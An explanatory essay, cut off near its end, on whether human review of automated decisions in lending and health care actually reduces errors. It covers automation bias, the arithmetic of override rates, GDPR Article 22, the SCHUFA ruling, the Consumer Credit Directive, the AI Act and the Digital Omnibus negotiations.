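# Human review of AI decisions in banking, health care and aviation: safeguard or reassurance?

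## What human review is for, and how it can reassure without protecting

Human review of an automated decision is any step at which a person examines what a computer system has decided or recommended and can change it. Banks rely on it when software scores loan applications, health insurers when software sorts claims, hospitals when software reads scans, and airlines when automatic systems help fly the aircraft. The reviewer is the person who checks the system's output, such as a loan officer, doctor or pilot. The affected person is the borrower, patient or passenger whose money, health or safety depends on that output. Review may correct the system's errors. It may also make people more willing to accept a decision, even when the reviewer has corrected nothing.

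A bank refuses a woman a loan on the recommendation of a scoring model, and its letter ends with the sentence "A member of our staff has reviewed this decision." That is true whether a loan officer spent twenty minutes on her file, had the authority to reverse the refusal, and judged it correct, or just clicked "confirm" on her file and two hundred others before lunch. She would probably like to know whether the review made a mistake less likely, whether anyone looked at her circumstances, why the bank refused her, and who will answer for it if the bank was wrong, but she can't learn any of this from that sentence.

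### Forms of review

Some of her uncertainty is about timing. An approval step comes before the decision takes effect, so the officer must confirm the refusal before the letter goes out. This can spare the applicant the error, but somebody has to look at every case. After-the-fact review comes once the decision has taken effect, and the bank may apply it to all decisions, a monthly sample, or only disputed ones. With a fast-moving system such as an autopilot, the reviewer usually has a power to stop or override, watching the system work and stepping in when something looks wrong. In every form, an override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the system's output.

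People who review single cases catch different problems from people who review many. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight, in which someone halts or corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies results over days or weeks and then retrains or redesigns the system. An officer reviewing refusals one by one is unlikely to notice that the model treats self-employed applicants too harshly. An analyst with a year of refusals might notice it quickly, but too late to help the applicants already refused. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends matching the form of oversight to the stakes, with a person involved in each decision when the sum is large or the people affected are vulnerable, and lighter monitoring elsewhere. For monitoring, the reviewer needs some signal that separates a bad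 action from a merely unusual one.

Review on request costs an institution least, and European data protection law gives people a right to it for some decisions. It also leaves the affected person to start the process. Green (2021) points out in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people must ask for a review after the decision has harmed them, that many lack the knowledge or means to ask, and that a remedy can be slow.

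### What the reviewer is there to do

Lawmakers who require a human reviewer rarely specify what that person should do. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles the reviewer could fill. Four matter most to the loan applicant: correcting errors, hearing her side, giving reasons for the decision, and establishing who is responsible for it.

Correction covers several kinds of mistake. The system may have a fact wrong. It may produce an answer that suits most cases but not the one under review. Crootof and colleagues describe software that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that transfusions are available, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who will refuse blood. The output may also match the data but reproduce a bias in them.

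In Michigan, human review apparently made a large difference. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect fraud. The system flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often did not check, and began taking tax refunds and wages from those who failed to reply. A later audit found that 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest in other ways, so review may not explain the whole gap. An error rate of 44% is also still dreadful for fraud accusations that a person had reviewed.

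Hearing the affected person can also help correct a decision, because she may know things that no database field records, such as a drop in income during parental leave. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely on quantifiable data and leave out qualitative data, which changes the nature of the decision. They do not think adding a person easily fixes this, because people and machines decide so differently that combining the two is extremely complicated.

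Crootof and colleagues observe that a reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while one who explains it only needs to understand how the system reached it. They think it fair to blame a reviewer who had the power, information, judgement and time to decide. A reviewer who is present but lacks these becomes what Elish and Hwang call a "liability sponge", a person who takes the blame for a failure that others caused.

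Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology blamed its users. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy investigative work. The officers could have investigated better, but they had not chosen the system.

Other roles on the list have little to do with the affected person. A reviewer may be there to slow a process down, to preserve a job, or to show that somebody has done something about automation. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many reviewers now serve mainly that last purpose. They add that professions defending their jobs tend to argue in terms of accuracy, which makes it hard to tell from the stated purpose what a reviewer is for.

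*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts four requirements from earlier research for a reviewer whose job is to reduce harm: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. At the bank, this means that the officer can reverse the refusal, can see and understand what the model relied on, is in a fit state to act on her own judgement, and is trying to find mistakes rather than clear the queue. The applicant cannot tell from the letter whether the officer meets any of these requirements.

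### Why a fair procedure persuades

She may well feel better for having read it. Perceived legitimacy is affected people's belief that a decision was rightly made and that they ought to accept it, and research on procedural justice shows that it depends strongly on process. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reviews this research, which began in the 1970s. The main finding is that people care enormously about how an authority reaches a decision, even when the decision goes against them. Researchers have replicated this finding with surveys and experiments in North America, Europe and Asia, in settings from lawsuits to policing to paying taxes.

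There are competing explanations for the good effect of a hearing. The original, instrumental theory held that people who can speak believe they have some control over the process. Later work put more weight on relationships. Tyler and Meares (2014) describe how people read their treatment by legal authorities as information about how those authorities regard them and the groups they belong to. On that account, a rude or silent refusal hurts a loan applicant both by denying her the loan and by showing her what the bank thinks of her. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, returned to the instrumental theory and found that having a say makes people think they will get what they want. If that is right, part of the good effect of a hearing depends on a prediction that may be false.

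According to *Human oversight of AI*, an In-Mind article on the psychology of oversight, people who hear that a human is involved tend to assume that somebody could explain the decision, could take individual circumstances into account, might be open to persuasion, and would be accountable if it went wrong. People also seem to think they understand human judgement better than they do. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) call this an illusion of understanding in *The Human Black-Box*. A loan applicant may have no more insight into a loan officer's reasoning than into a model's, but she feels she understands the officer's better.

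MacCoun called procedural fairness a double-edged sword. If people accept unwelcome decisions because the procedure looked fair, they will accept wrong decisions for the same reason. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) treats legitimacy as recognition by the people a system governs, and argues that an accurate system can lack it. On that view, an inaccurate system can presumably be legitimate.

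A legitimacy signal is a visible feature, such as a named reviewer, that raises perceived legitimacy whether or not it improves decisions. It is informative only if it is harder for a bad system to produce than for a good one. Suppose that half of all banks review refusals carefully, and that all of these careful banks and nine in ten careless ones include the sentence about staff review in their letters. An applicant who reads it should raise her estimate that her bank is careful from 50% to only about 53%. The increase is small because the sentence costs almost nothing to add, and a careless bank can add it as easily as a careful one. Now suppose the careful banks all pass an outside test of their reviewers and publish the results, but only one careless bank in ten could pass. An applicant who sees a good result should raise her estimate to about 91%. These figures are invented, but the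 same reasoning applies to any claim that a person was involved.

### The critics, and a reply

Most writing on the subject asks whether a human is involved in a decision. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, added the question of whether one appears to be. Crossing the two gives four cases. In ordinary adjudication a person decides and everyone can see it. In full automation no person decides and nobody is led to think otherwise. In "faux automation" hidden workers do what customers take to be the work of a machine. What bears on the loan letter is "skeuomorphic humanity", in which people perceive a human decision-maker where none exists. (A skeuomorph is a design feature that has lost its function and survives as ornament, like the shutter click of a phone camera.)

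A human can reassure people without having any power to help them. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues give the example of a clerk at an American motor vehicle office who turns someone away because their insurance card is on a phone instead of on paper. Seeing a person behind the desk, the visitor thinks a good argument might work and makes one, but the clerk has no authority to make exceptions. They call this a bait-and-switch, since it calms people without giving them any recourse. It also harms public debate, because citizens who think people are making the decisions have no reason to ask whether they want machines to make them.

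Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. All of them rely on people being able to oversee the algorithms, but Green concludes that the great majority of research suggests they cannot. The main obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output despite evidence that it is wrong. It causes errors of omission, when people fail to act because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, when they follow advice that other information contradicts. Training reduces the bias but does not remove it, and explanations of the system's output have sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more.

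Reviewers who override the system can also do harm. In several American jurisdictions, judges overrode algorithmic recommendations to release defendants and detained them instead, and judges were often harsher to Black defendants than to white ones with the same risk score. But child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors. Green also acknowledges that some designs help, such as asking reviewers to commit to a preliminary judgement before they see the algorithm's. The research therefore supports pessimism about review as institutions usually arrange it, but leaves open how much better it could get.

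Green concludes from this that requiring human review lets agencies adopt tools they should have rejected. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial score predicting reoffending, when sentencing, so long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green's objection is hard to answer. Courts have no reason to use a score that changes no sentences, and if it does change them, the worries about its accuracy and fairness remain, and judicial discretion has only made them easier to set aside. He wants agencies to justify the algorithm itself first, show evidence that any planned human oversight works, and get public approval before using it.

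Crootof and colleagues object less to human review than to how carelessly lawmakers prescribe it. They describe a trap in which a regulator notices something that machines do badly, adds a person who does it well, and expects to get the strengths of both. But working with the machine changes the person's job, often into long stretches of vigilance, which people are known to be bad at. They propose stating the reviewer's role openly and regulating the whole arrangement of people, software and workplace.

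The newest of these critiques, *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), compares talk of a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies advertise an environmental virtue and keep quiet about the rest. The phrase comes from control engineering, where a person receives readings from a machine and sends instructions back to it. In everyday speech, though, keeping someone in the loop just means keeping them informed. A vendor can therefore use the phrase to suggest that a person controls a system when that person only receives information from it. *Humanwashing* advises readers who meet the phrase to ask what effect the person has on decisions and whether anyone has evidence of that effect. Because it analyses language and leaves the study of reviewers at work to later research, it doesn't show how common humanwashing is.

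Defenders of review can reply that accuracy is not the only thing at stake. On this view, someone who is refused a loan or imprisoned has a claim to know why and to respond, even if the machine makes fewer mistakes than any official. Crootof and colleagues accept that a court might reasonably keep a human judge in sentencing for this reason, even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues likewise see a case for the appearance of human involvement, since many people feel that a grave diagnosis should come from a person, however the hospital reached it. Abiri holds that rightful authority requires understandable reasons and a credible second look, as well as safety and accuracy.

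The reply is sound, but it justifies less than its users may hope. Reasons are still valuable when the person giving them cannot change the outcome, provided they are the true reasons and the person admits to having no say. An officer who invents a plausible explanation for a score she does not understand is giving a rationalisation. A hearing requires more, because people speak at one thinking they may change the result. If they cannot, the official's politeness does not make up for it. Neither giving reasons nor holding a hearing entitles a bank to tell the applicant that review made its decision more accurate, which is a separate claim that has to be settled by arithmetic.

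### When review reduces errors

Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that reviewers catch and put right, and *f* the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change. Review repairs *e·d* of all decisions and breaks (1 − *e*)·*f*. It reduces the number of errors only if

*e·d* > (1 − *e*)·*f*.

Suppose a bank makes 10,000 automated decisions, of which 500 (5%) are wrong and 9,500 are correct. The table compares two teams of reviewers. The numbers are illustrative.

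| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught (*d*) | 20% | 60% |
| Correct outputs spoiled (*f*) | 2% | 1% |
| Decisions repaired | 100 | 300 |
| Decisions broken | 190 | 95 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 590 | 295 |
| Override rate | 2.9% | 3.95% |
| Overrides that were right | 34% | 76% |

Team A leaves the bank with more errors than it would have had with no reviewers, while Team B removes two fifths of them. Yet their override rates, meaning the share of all reviewed outputs that reviewers change, differ by only about one percentage point. The rates could easily be identical, since a team that corrected 100 wrong decisions and made 295 correct ones wrong would have exactly Team B's rate. Some official guidance treats frequent agreement with the algorithm as a warning that review has become a formality, and a rate near zero is suspicious. But a higher rate shows only that reviewers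 are active, not whether they are good at catching errors without adding new ones.

Signal detection theory, developed for tasks that involve picking out a signal from noise, provides a standard way to express the difference. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) use it to analyse oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. Sensitivity is *d′* = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*FA*), where *H* is the share of errors caught, *FA* the share of correct items wrongly changed, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Team A scores about 1.2 and Team B about 2.6. Unlike the override rate, *d′* measures how well reviewers tell right outputs from wrong ones separately from how willing they are to intervene.

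Some mistakes do more harm than others, so a team that introduces more errors than it corrects can still do good overall. Team A introduces 1.9 errors for each one it corrects, so it does more good than harm if the errors it corrects are more than 1.9 times as harmful as those it introduces. A hospital might accept that ratio if the team prevents missed cancers but orders some unnecessary second scans. A bank would have to say whose losses it was counting, because a wrongly refused loan hurts the applicant, while a wrongly granted one may hurt both the applicant and the bank.

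The condition also gets harder to meet as the system improves. Rearranged, it requires *d/f* to exceed (1 − *e*)/*e*. With 5% of outputs wrong, reviewers must be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong output as a correct one. With 1% wrong, they must be more than 99 times as likely. If Team B reviewed the better system, it would repair 60 decisions and break 99. The same reviewers who improved the earlier system's results would make this one's worse, even though their skill had not changed.

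In-Mind has a hospital example with the same structure, in which a diagnostic tool is right in 90% of cases and doctors are right in 80%. If each diagnosis is a yes or no, the doctors' mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, and the doctors always follow their own view, then in every 100 cases they correct 8 of the tool's wrong diagnoses and overturn 18 of its right ones. Accuracy falls to 80%, the same as without the tool. Real doctors would defer some of the time, which helps only if they defer in the right cases.

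Experiments are consistent with this. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. This shortfall appeared in decision tasks and where the AI outperformed the people, while the combination beat both where the AI did not outperform them. An average over many tasks does not show what happens at one bank or clinic, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a reviewer improves a good system.

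Meeting that burden means measuring *d* and *f*, which requires knowing the right answers independently of both the system and the reviewer. One method is to plant cases with known answers among the real ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, warns that a test which counts only the errors caught "rewards suspicion", because a candidate could score well by changing everything. It therefore includes true but surprising statements alongside the false ones and scores both. Radiology departments can try something similar with old scans whose outcome later became clear. This is harder for lenders, because when a bank refuses an applicant, nobody finds out whether she would have repaid.

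## The European right to have a human reconsider a credit decision

If the woman whose bank refused her a loan lives in the European Union, she may be able to rely on the law as well as the sentence in the bank's letter. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018, and its Article 22 limits the decisions that organisations may leave to machines alone. Where it allows such a decision, it usually gives the affected person a right to human intervention, meaning a right to have a human reconsider the decision. Whether she has that right depends on what happened inside the bank before it sent the letter, which she knows very little about.

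### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. A decision has legal effects when it changes someone's legal position, as when an authority withdraws a benefit. Refusing a loan usually doesn't do this, because nobody has a general right to borrow, so the refusal has to count as similarly significant. It usually does, because the regulation's recitals, the non-binding explanatory paragraphs that guide its interpretation, give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

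The word "solely" is harder to interpret. In guidance from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities took the view that a token gesture by an employee does not take a decision outside Article 22. They expected meaningful human involvement, meaning review by someone with the competence, information, time and authority to change the outcome. Britain and California have since written their own definitions, but Article 22 contains none, and the guidance does not bind the courts.

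A lender may still decide by machine alone in three situations: when this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the applicant, when EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or when she has given explicit consent. If the lender relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. She can ask free of charge, and the lender normally has a month to tell her what it has done, with up to two more months if the request is complex.

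The article does not specify who the human should be or what that person should read. A bank has probably complied if its officer reopens the file, considers what the applicant has written and refuses her again, since her right to a second look does not include a right to a loan.

### How an approval step can remove the right

Suppose two banks use the same scoring model and both refuse a woman credit. At the first, software makes the decision and sends the letter. She writes back that the model counted a year of study as a year of unemployment, an officer opens the file, and the bank reverses the refusal. At the second, an officer confirms every refusal before the letter goes out, getting through two hundred files in a four-hour morning, or 72 seconds each. If those 72 seconds count as human involvement, the decision was not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply, so she cannot use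 it to demand another look, give her side or contest the result.

So an approval step that catches no errors can leave the applicant worse off than having no approval step. It also weakens her claim to an explanation, because the GDPR ties the duty to give people meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision to decisions under Article 22. The bank no longer has a duty to reconsider individual cases and only needs someone to quickly click through all of them.

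She can answer that a 72-second confirmation is not meaningful review, so the decision was still fully automated. The authorities' guidance supports her. But the evidence is in the bank's logs, and she has only a letter saying that a member of staff reviewed the decision. A regulator could ask for the logs, since the GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply, but someone first has to persuade the regulator to look into the case.

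She keeps some rights whatever the officer did. She can ask for a copy of her data and have mistakes in it corrected, which may be enough if the refusal rested on somebody else's unpaid debt. These rights won't help if the judgement was wrong but based on accurate data. The gap isn't unique to Europe. Many of the policies that Green surveyed also depend on the word "solely", and any such rule can have the same gap.

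### When a score is itself the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the gap on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will meet their payment commitments and sells this score to banks, shops and landlords, but does not lend money itself. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but would not disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, she sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether the score fell under Article 22.

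SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The Court disagreed, reading "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation. The calculation was plainly automated. The Court judged its effect on the applicant from the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score almost always led to a refusal. It concluded that an agency producing such a score is itself making an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

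The Court supported this reading by pointing to the risk of evasion. If only the lender's act counted as a decision, the agency would owe the applicant nothing under Article 22, and the lender would usually be unable to explain a score it had bought, leaving her with no explanation from either company. The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which organisations must respect whether or not anyone complains.

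This matters a great deal for the woman at the second bank if the bank bought its score. The decision now counts as made before the officer sees the file, so the officer's quick confirmation comes too late to make it human. The agency also needs one of the three exceptions to calculate the score lawfully. It usually has no contract with the applicant, so much may depend on national law. The Wiesbaden court doubted that the German provision on scoring was good enough, and the Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

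However, the judgment helps her less than it first appears to. Her claim to human intervention is against the agency, which can recalculate a score but cannot grant a loan. She also has to show that the lender draws strongly on the score, and the Court set no threshold for this. If a bank receives 1,000 applicants with insufficient scores and lends to 20 of them, it refuses 98%, which would surely qualify. If it lends to 300, it is unclear whether the test is met. After the judgment, SCHUFA maintained that most of its customers treat the score as important but not as decisive on its own, a claim that an applicant cannot check.

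Many banks also score applicants with their own models. The Court's broad reading of "decision" seems to cover an internal score that officers almost always follow. I would be surprised if a court let a bank avoid Article 22 by scoring applicants in-house.

The argument about evasion is weaker there, though, because one company controls both the model and the decision and can explain both. National courts will have to settle the point.

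### The explanation she is owed

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the decision was based on. The Court of Justice addressed this problem on 27 February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because the agency's automated assessment found the customer's finances inadequate. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give meaningful information about the logic involved, and a federal court agreed that the agency had failed to do so. The customer still received no explanation, because the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to act on the ground that the agency had already given enough information.

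The Court held that people in this position can require a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. Handing over an algorithm, or a detailed account of every step in the calculation, would not meet this requirement. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person the extent to which different data would have changed the result.

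Telling an applicant what would have changed the decision could make human review more useful, as an invented example shows. Suppose a lender requires 600 points and the applicant has 580, having lost 40 because of an unpaid electricity bill. She would learn almost nothing from a list of sixty variables and their weights, and very little from the phrase "payment history". If the lender tells her that she would have scored 620 without the bill, she can reply that it belonged to the previous tenant. The officer who reconsiders her case can then check that claim, whereas otherwise he might just look at the same score again and agree with it.

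Agencies can no longer refuse an explanation simply by invoking trade secrets. An agency that believes an explanation would reveal protected information must give that information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests case by case. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a general rule, denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret. However, the right to an explanation still depends on Article 22, so applicants cannot count on it if real human judgement went into the decision to refuse them.

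### A wider right for consumer borrowers

Article 18 of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive instead lets a borrower ask for human intervention whenever the assessment of her creditworthiness *involves* automated processing of personal data. The article omits the word "solely", so her right no longer depends on whether an officer spent 72 seconds or an hour on her file, or on whether the bank drew strongly on the score.

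The directive also gives her the right to receive a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, and to express her point of view. She can then request a review of both the assessment and the loan decision. Unlike a request to a credit agency under SCHUFA, this request goes to the company that can lend her the money.

A lender that refuses an applicant must also tell her that it used automated processing, that she has a right to a human assessment, and how to contest the refusal. This partly answers Green's complaint that people often lack the knowledge to ask for a review. She must still ask for one, however, and the directive leaves open whether the officer who confirmed the refusal may also reconsider it.

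The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. National governments had to write it into their own law by 20 November 2025 and apply it from 20 November 2026, so the right is about two weeks old. France passed its measures by ordinance in September 2025. It is unclear how many of the other 26 states have a complete law in force, and a government can report that it has transposed a directive without having done so faithfully. Borrowers depend on the national law because they generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private bank. Where that law is missing or incomplete, they have to ask a court to interpret existing law in light of the directive, or fall back on Article 22.

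### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead regulates the system and the people who oversee it. It classes AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for detecting fraud. It is debatable whether this includes the traditional scorecard, which is often a simple statistical formula with fixed weights. The same doubt does not arise under Article 22 and the Consumer Credit Directive, because they apply to automated processing of any kind.

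Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, the company that develops the system, which must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the bank, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them.

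Statutes rarely name a psychological bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine what doing so achieves. They argue that the Act puts the awareness requirement on providers, although much of the bias comes from the system's design and the setting in which people use it. At a bank, the developer could put a warning on the screen, but the bank decides whether an officer must clear two hundred files before lunch. They also question whether lawmakers should have settled for awareness instead of regulating the risk itself. An authority would find awareness hard to enforce, since an officer may know about automation bias and still agree with a wrong score, and her agreement alone doesn't show whether bias caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to draw on research into how people work with AI.

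None of this gives the refused applicant a right to call on the overseer. Article 86 gives her a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, so it can apply even when a human contributed to the decision. It applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. A lender that buys a finished score might also argue that the agency is the deployer, which would bring back the problem of two companies each holding the other responsible.

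A bank could comply with Article 14 of the AI Act by monitoring its system without approving each decision. If it chooses to have an officer approve every refusal, and her involvement is meaningful, Article 22 of the GDPR no longer applies to the refusals, and applicants lose its right to human review. This may be a fair exchange if the officer really does judge each case, but not if she lacks the time to use the training and authority that the AI Act requires and a court still accepts them as proof that she was involved.

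The table shows what someone refused an ordinary consumer loan can ask for, depending on how the lender made the decision. It is based on the assumptions that national law fully reflects the directive and that the score comes from a high-risk AI system.

| How the lender refused her | GDPR, Article 22 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software refused her and nobody looked | Human intervention from the lender | Explanation and review by the lender | Explanation, unless other EU law already gives it |
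| An officer confirmed a bought-in score, as officers there almost always do | Human intervention from the agency, after SCHUFA | Explanation and review by the lender | Explanation, unless other EU law already gives it |
| An officer weighed the score against other evidence and could have lent | None | Explanation and review by the lender | Explanation, unless other EU law already gives it |

The AI Act's high-risk duties for credit scoring were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, had wanted to tie the date to the availability of technical standards, but the European Parliament insisted on a fixed deadline. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from Articles 14 and 26, but it depends on the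 same classification of systems as high-risk, so borrowers probably have to wait for it too.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

The postponement was one half of the Digital Omnibus package, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 to simplify EU digital law. According to Rijo, the Commission expected the package to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The other half, on data and privacy, is still under negotiation and would rewrite Article 22.

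The Commission's wording appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a working draft from February. (The Council represents the national governments, and its Presidency is the government chairing it at the time.) The Commission proposed replacing the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a rule that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three familiar exceptions applies. It added that automation can be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". The Commission did not change the third paragraph of Article 22, which contains the right to human intervention.

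The strongest argument for the change concerns the word "necessary". Given enough time, a person can assess almost any loan application, so on a strict reading automation is almost never necessary and the contract exception covers very little. Lenders must then rely on consent or add an employee whose review is only a formality. The Commission justified its wording on grounds of legal certainty, and businesses have welcomed it for that reason. The change would arguably help some borrowers too, because a bank that felt safe automating openly would have less reason to add a token approval step, and its applicants would keep the right to a proper review afterwards.

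EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, opposes the rewrite. It objects that the Commission turned a prohibition with limited exceptions into a conditional permission. It also expects the looser test of necessity to make automation the default in employment, credit and access to services, and to reduce human intervention to a formality.

The objection about permission is logically weak, because "not unless" and "only if" allow exactly the same decisions. Courts are likely to read them differently, though, since judges tend to interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and the Court of Justice relied on the idea of a prohibition in SCHUFA. EDRi's objection about necessity is stronger. The Commission's accompanying recital would have lenders choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions, without considering whether a person could read the file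 instead.

EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* records that the Council Presidency deleted the proposed change to Article 22, along with its recital, in the February compromise. A reduced version returned two months later. In an explanatory note of 17 April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (Council of the EU, 2026), the Presidency told delegations that its new text preserved the prohibition with limited exemptions. The point about necessity, that lenders need not show that only a machine could have taken the decision, now appeared in the recital. A further draft in May (Council of the EU, 2026) restored the words "right not to be subject" and restated the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision.

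Putting the point in a recital is a compromise that satisfies neither side. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, complains that the Council "trims the statute, fattens the recitals" and so gives more power to the regulators whose strict readings made reform necessary. He is writing about the whole package, but his criticism also fits the treatment of necessity in Article 22. A lender could cite the recital in its favour, but a regulator or court would still decide how much weight to give it.

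Member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Public discussion has mostly been about issues other than Article 22. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) concentrates on trade secrets, weaker data protection and the use of personal data to train AI, and *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) on cookies and the definition of personal data. If the position follows the spring drafts on Article 22, a refused borrower would keep her existing rights, but lenders could more easily justify automating the refusal.

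The law has not changed yet. Negotiations can begin only when Parliament has its own position, which Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects in February 2027. There are signs that Parliament will favour safeguards. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a joint draft from the civil liberties and industry committees that largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft. But members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and the privacy group noyb judged that 248 of those from the centre-right EPP, Parliament's largest group, would weaken privacy.

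### How often borrowers use the right

Nobody appears to have published figures on how many refused borrowers in Europe ask for human intervention, or how many of them then get the loan. The GDPR requires lenders to answer these requests but not to publish how many they receive. Court cases are a poor substitute for these figures. SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria were both brought by people willing to spend years in litigation, and both were mainly about what an agency had to disclose, so neither shows how often human review changes a lending decision.

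If lenders did publish figures on reviews, the obvious one would be the overturn rate, the share of reviewed decisions that are reversed. The number of people who ask for a review matters just as much. Suppose two banks each refuse 10,000 people, 500 of them wrongly. At the first, 100 people ask for a review and the bank reverses 40 refusals, an overturn rate of 40%. At the second, 1,000 people ask and the bank reverses 150, a rate of 15%. If every reversal was right, the first bank has corrected only 8% of its wrong refusals, while the second has corrected 30%.

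Reversed refusals could also give lenders some evidence they otherwise lack, because a bank finds out whether applicants accepted after a review repay their loans. If they repay about as reliably as applicants whom the model only just approved, the reviewers are probably finding real mistakes. If they default much more often, the reviewers may just be giving way to people who argue well. Applicants who ask for a review are unlikely to be typical of everyone the bank refused, so the bank could not use this comparison to determine how many unchallenged refusals were mistakes.

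## How bank customers and patients respond when a human is involved

Researchers can test how much a human's involvement reassures bank customers and patients by keeping the advice the same, changing what people read about its source, and comparing their responses. Because the advice is the same, any difference in their responses can't be due to better advice.

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) measured both in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, an experiment with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting its customers invest in other people's personal loans. The customers in the experiment were therefore lenders, and each decided whether to put money into a stranger's loan, with advice they were free to ignore.

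### What the bankers added

The researchers first trained a neural network on about a million past loans from an online lending platform. The network used seven facts about each loan, including the interest rate and the borrower's income and occupation, to predict whether the borrower would default. It was right for 73% of the loans they had held back for testing. It placed each loan on the bank's seven-step risk scale and recommended investing if the expected payoff was higher than the value of keeping the money.

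In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten loans. For each loan, they rated the risk and recommended for or against investing, then saw the AI's risk rating and gave both answers again. The researchers hid the AI's recommendation so that the bankers couldn't copy it. The banker's second answer was final, which made the banker an approval step between the AI and the customer. The researchers picked two of each banker's recommendations at random and paid €10 for each one that proved correct. The task took about ten minutes, or half a minute for each of the twenty recommendations.

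Seeing the AI's rating raised the bankers' agreement with its hidden recommendations from about 59% to 70%. Their final recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, but a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 23% of the time (p = 0.23). Yang and colleagues reasonably conclude that the bankers did not compromise the quality of the advice. However, with only 27 bankers, the figures are also compatible with a real accuracy loss of up to about eight percentage points.

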